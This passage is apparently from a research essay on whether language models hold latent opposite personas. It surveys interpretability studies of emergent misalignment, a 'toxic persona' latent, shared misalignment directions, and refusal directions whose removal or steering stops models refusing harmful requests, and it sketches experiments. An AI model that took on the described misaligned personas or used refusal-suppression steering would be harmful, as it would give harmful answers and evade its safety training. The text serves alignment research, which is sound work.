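| Latent opposite persona | The elicited state lies past neutral on the negative side, and resetting it stops −P | Little change | Little change |
| General misalignment direction | No consistent change | Rises whatever trait was trained, and removing it reduces many kinds of bad behaviour | May fall |
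| Ordinary jailbreak | Stays where training put it | Little change | Falls, and restoring it brings refusals back |
| Return to base-model behaviour | Goes back to neutral and no further | Goes back to the base model's level | Goes back to the base model's level |

A state on the negative side isn't enough to support claim (a). Any model that can praise croissants may use a like-or-dislike direction to do so, whether or not anyone has trained it to hate them. The researcher therefore has to give the same croissant-lover prompt to both copies and compare where they end up. If the prompt moves the neutral copy from 0 to −2 and the croissant-hating copy from +4 to −2, the croissant-hating copy has moved three times as far but is no more of a croissant-lover than the neutral one. If the croissant-hating copy ended at −4 instead, that would suggest that training had made the opposite more extreme.

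### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed search for a bad character inside a commercial model. The researchers work at OpenAI and could examine GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder rather than choosing a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. This dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called latents.

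"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data. It ranked latents, which are features a sparse autoencoder extracts from that activity, by how much they rose across nine misaligned models, then steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000. Adding the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest was latent #10, labeled "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that ask for a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character.

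The toxic persona latent looks more like a stock villain than a reversed ChatGPT. Most of the other nine latents related to sarcasm or fiction, and each produced a different mix of bad behaviour. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire latent did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another, as they did in the behavioural studies. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activation of a latent for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice increased the activation of one for understatement.

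One of the ten latents resembles a reversal. Latent 340 responds to sarcastic descriptions of what not to do, the opposite of common sense. A model could use it to turn good advice into bad without having an opposite character. If a croissant-hating model can easily argue the other side, researchers should check whether this is due to a similar general ability by testing whether the same latent also reverses opinions the model wasn't trained to hold.

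Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. If safety training created the bad character, these versions should have been harder to corrupt. However, they had been through other post-training, which rewarded them for answering everything.

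The method is also better at finding some personas than others. The researchers built the dictionary from GPT-4o's pre-training text because they expected the important features to form during pre-training. A persona that post-training had created from nothing might have no entry in the dictionary, in which case its activity would be spread over many unrelated latents. To look for such a persona, a researcher would need a second dictionary built from the assistant's conversations.

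Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning again strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for the assistant's identity. Steering a single latent made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of replies. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found stories about villains and domination. The available evidence from the open models therefore also points to characters from pre-training.

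### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If a general misalignment direction exists, different kinds of bad training data should all push a model along it. Soligo and colleagues reported this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activations during good replies from its average during bad ones. Adding the difference to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved their behaviour. According to Li and colleagues, directions from models trained on different bad data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

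Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network behind such directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, by how far each moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. If each model's top five had been chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be less than one in 1,000.

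They next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced.

| Bad advice in training | Misaligned replies | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers, which makes them a good control. However, the test used only nine prompts. At least a tenth of the replies remained misaligned in every model, so these heads are not the whole mechanism.

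All three datasets consist of requests for advice and answers to them. When Li and colleagues tried other formats, the agreement largely disappeared.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | +0.80 |
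| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The direction therefore depends on the format of the training data as well as its content. In one test, removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a direction that all misaligned models share. They report no matching test with a random direction, so it is unclear whether removing many other directions would have raised the rate by a similar amount.

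Training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos, moved it in a similar direction to training it to give dangerous medical advice, with a cosine of +0.80. This is a problem for testing inversion with a morally neutral trait such as hating croissants, because the test relies on a general misalignment direction not affecting that trait. Perhaps the shared direction represents giving answers that a sensible assistant wouldn't give. Hating croissants is a much more ordinary opinion, so it may overlap less, but a researcher should measure the overlap before treating the trait as neutral.

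An evil persona elicited by a prompt may also differ from the state that fine-tuning produces. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers became less evil as the questions grew less similar to its training data, as measured inside the original model. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 in fine-tuned models, but only −0.08 in models that a prompt had told to be evil. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply install an evil persona. But the prompted correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, and in Olmo the prompted and fine-tuned versions were almost the same. It is therefore unclear whether an evil-persona direction derived from prompts also describes a fine-tuned model.

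### Which characters lie opposite the assistant

Lu and colleagues mapped the characters that three open models can play, making it possible to ask which is furthest from the assistant. They gave each model five prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed.

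In all three models, the largest difference was between assistant-like roles and fantastical or dramatic ones. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, tricksters, ghosts and hermits were at the other. The assistant itself was very near the evaluators' end, but on each of the next nine dimensions it was well away from both extremes. Qwen's third dimension, for example, had caregivers and counsellors at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other.

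A character near the middle of a dimension has no opposite on that dimension. The assistant has a clear opposite on only one dimension, where the characters at the other end are bards and ghosts. A saboteur differs greatly from the assistant, but in another respect. This counts against the strong version of inversion, in which the opposite of the whole assistant is a hostile character that takes only one or two bits of information to specify.

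Steering the models away from the assistant gave similar results. Lu and colleagues steered along an "assistant axis", the assistant's average activations minus the average for all the other roles. When a prompt assigned Qwen the role of an economist, moderate steering made it claim to be an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Neither result resembles an obstructive or deceitful opposite of the assistant.

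But the far end of this axis is defined as the average of the roles on the researchers' list, so it may not resemble any one of them. To test inversion directly, someone could measure the assistant's traits, write a prompt for a character with every trait reversed, and see where that character falls. If it were directly opposite the assistant after post-training but not in the base model, post-training would have created the opposition.

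The evidence so far suggests that most of the persona dimensions form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same replies through Gemma's base model, they found nearly identical dimensions. Steering two base models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have moved the models toward helpful characters they had already learned in pretraining.

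The axis also helps separate a change of persona from an ordinary jailbreak. Lu and colleagues kept Qwen and Llama from moving far from the assistant persona by raising the projection onto the axis to a fixed minimum whenever it fell lower. This cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability. Many of these jailbreaks therefore worked partly by moving the model away from the assistant persona. The rest may have worked in some other way, or the minimum may have been too low to stop them.

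### Refusal and persona in one model

Refusal is the obvious thing to measure in a jailbreak that doesn't change the model's character. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction at every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both results can be explained without an opposite persona.

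Later work has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026) summarises one study in which many directions could each control refusal, and another that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety or on an unclear request. Steering with any of them had much the same effect on the refusal rate. The directions seem to share a core, with additional features that affect the style of the refusal.

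The style of a refusal can distort the measurements. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an intervention late in a Gemma model that turned statements like "I cannot provide instructions" into warnings that the request was dangerous. A program that counts refusals by searching for "I cannot" would report a successful jailbreak, although the model had revealed nothing.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured persona, refusal and the assistant axis in the same two models, which is close to what is needed to test the rival explanations. Their persona direction was for a compliant character, one who gives people what they ask for without warnings.

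| Pair of directions | Cosine in Llama | Cosine in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and assistant axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and assistant axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so these relationships are real but weak. The compliance direction is not the opposite of the refusal direction in either model. It also points slightly toward the assistant end of the assistant axis, so a character who complies with everything is not the assistant's opposite.

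Steering Llama toward compliance nevertheless cut its refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Only 42.2% of the replies counted as real compliance, and more than half were incoherent or gave only part of what the user wanted. Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts as a gate on refusal, because they couldn't explain the drop by the compliance direction cancelling the refusal direction. Cancellation may still explain part of it, because they added the compliance direction at three times a reference length. With a cosine of −0.18 between the two directions, this also moved the model about 0.54 of that length against refusal, and about 0.84 in Qwen.

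Removing the compliance direction at layer 20 produced their most striking result, bringing Llama's refusals back to 96.8%. But they had also added it at layer 20, so the removal mostly cancelled their own intervention. Removal at layer 18 failed because it came before the addition. In a fairer test at layer 22, removing the compliance direction restored refusals to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The persona direction therefore suppresses refusals mostly after layer 22.

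A fall in refusals is poor evidence of an ordinary jailbreak because a change of persona can also cause it, so experiments need to measure the persona direction too. The results can also depend on the judge. When the researchers added refusal at layer 14 and compliance at layer 20, one judge rated 98.1% of Llama's replies unsafe, while another gave them a harmfulness score of 0.8%. Researchers who relied on either judge alone could reach the wrong conclusion about what the model was doing.

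### A circuit that runs backwards

MadHatter proposed a more mechanical form of inversion in the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Suppose that part of a network turns an internal value X into good behaviour, and that X is positive in every training example. Training strengthens this connection but provides no signal to correct what happens when X is negative. If an unusual prompt later makes X negative, the connection may produce the opposite behaviour.

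In the simplest case, the output is w × X, where w is the strength of the connection. If training raises w from 1 to 3, the output at X = 2 rises from 2 to 6, and the output at X = −2 falls from −2 to −6. More training toward P would then make −P more extreme, which resembles claim (a). This would happen even if the training text contained no stories, hidden loyalties or villains.

Whether a real network behaves like this depends on how it handles negative values. Many networks replace them with zero, so a negative X would switch the behaviour off, leaving not-P. But many recent language models multiply two internal values in parts of each layer, so changing the sign of one can reverse the result.

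MadHatter tested two parts of the idea. The first test used a program that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while receiving an extra input that hardly varied. When MadHatter moved that input far from its usual value, the program became incompetent. In the second test, MadHatter found neurons in GPT-2 small whose values were normally slightly negative but could be made positive by a suitable prompt. MadHatter could not look for a complete example without the weights of a model trained with RLHF.

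Roman Leventov replied that incompetence at balancing the pole is only a failure to balance it, not the opposite of balancing it. The opposite would be a skilled effort to drop it, so a reversed controller should drop the pole faster than one that pushes at random. MadHatter did not report this comparison. The GPT-2 check shows that a prompt can change a neuron's sign, but not that this reverses any behaviour.

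Researchers now have better tools for a complete test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to trace behaviour to individual neurons, and finds that the resulting descriptions are as sparse as those based on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A researcher could apply this method to the croissant experiment in four steps.

1. Trace the neurons that contribute most to the trained model's dislike of croissants.
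2. Keep those whose sign was the same throughout the training conversations.
3. Reverse their signs in models trained on different amounts of P, and record whether each model praises croissants, has no opinion or produces nonsense.
4. Search for ordinary prompts that reverse the same neurons without any intervention.

The conjecture predicts praise in the third step, and more of it after more training. The fourth step is needed because a reversal that no prompt can produce doesn't make −P easier to elicit. Without that step, the result would only show what happens when someone alters the model's internals.

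### How a direction can mislead

Steering has the same problem, because subtracting any direction from any model will have some effect. If a croissant-hating model becomes enthusiastic about croissants when a researcher subtracts its training direction, the subtraction may have created the enthusiasm. To show that the model was already disposed to it, the researcher has to find the same internal state in response to a prompt, without steering.

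Subtraction may also just remove a trait and leave not-P, as the disclaimers in *Personality Vector* suggest. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem giving conditions under which subtracting one trait's direction suppresses that trait and preserves another.

Zhong and Li have better evidence that some traits behave like opposites. They found separate directions for eight traits in four pairs, such as hostile and patient, and the two directions in each pair had roughly mirror-image effects on the model's replies. But each direction came from contrasting prompts for the trait with prompts against it. If the prompts against hostility described a patient person, the method itself produced part of the symmetry. Using neutral prompts as the comparison would show how much of the symmetry came from the method.

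Comparing how far a model can be steered in each direction is also misleading. *PERSONA* reports higher scores for carelessness than for dependability, but the model was already highly dependable before steering (93.5 on the questionnaire), so it had much more room to become careless than to become more dependable. Similarly, a model trained to hate croissants in 99% of its replies would have little room to hate them more often.

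A failed search for an opposite persona is weak evidence that none exists, too. The standard method needs replies that show the trait, and a model that refuses to act it out won't supply them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait direction that this method couldn't extract but that worked when researchers took it from a related fine-tuned model. Averages can also hide a rare persona. One that appeared in one conversation in 200 would contribute only 0.5% of the average activations. A single direction might also fail to capture the persona if its behaviour depended on a combination of conditions.

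Finally, two internal states can look alike and lead to different behaviour. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes replacing a model's stored record of earlier text with the record from a different persona. The replacement brought early, middle and late layers close to the target persona's direction, with alignment scores of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.84, but only the replacement in the middle layers made the model use the persona's characteristic words while keeping its normal variety of vocabulary. A cosine close to −1 between a flipped state and the training direction would therefore need supporting evidence from the model's behaviour.

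### A double dissociation

Neuropsychologists argue that two abilities are separate when one kind of brain injury impairs only the first and another kind impairs only the second. One injury that impairs only the first is not enough to show this, because the first ability could be more fragile. The same reasoning can distinguish an opposite persona from a jailbreak inside a model.

The experiment could use the croissant-hating model, with some examples of refusing harmful requests added to its training. The researcher would bring out three behaviours in separate tests:

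- croissant praise, using a prompt that asks for the opposite of the model's usual character;
- harmful answers, using a jailbreak that involves no persona, such as a meaningless string of characters after the request;
- misaligned answers to unrelated questions, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on bad medical advice.

The researcher would then repeat each test, resetting one direction at a time. They would reset the training direction to its average in the neutral copy, and the refusal and misalignment directions to their usual levels in the model before the jailbreak or the bad advice. The table uses invented percentages to show the expected result if the three behaviours have separate causes.

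| Behaviour | No reset | Training direction reset | Refusal direction reset | Misalignment direction reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant praise | 70% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Harmful answers | 60% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Misaligned answers | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |

The first two rows show the double dissociation between persona and jailbreak. Resetting the training direction stops the praise but not the harmful answers, and resetting the refusal direction does the opposite. If resetting the misalignment direction also stopped the praise, the croissant-lover would be part of a general shift. If the praise continued after every reset, it would depend on something outside the three directions, and the researcher would have learned little about its cause.

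The neutral copy needs the same tests. Suppose it praises croissants 50% of the time after the prompt and 20% after the reset. The training direction then affects praise in both copies, so it is probably an ordinary direction for liking or disliking croissants. The case for inversion then depends on the difference between 70% and 50%, and on the croissant-hating copy ending up further past neutral than the other.

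The three directions must also be distinct enough to reset separately. If two of them have a cosine of 0.3, moving the model four units along one moves it 1.2 units along the other, so the researcher should remove the overlap first. Each reset needs to be compared with moves of the same size along about ten random directions. Li and colleagues found that directions change with the format of the data, so the researcher should derive the directions from one format and use test questions in several.

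If P is politeness, resetting either the training direction or the misalignment direction might make a rude villain polite again, so the results would be harder to interpret.
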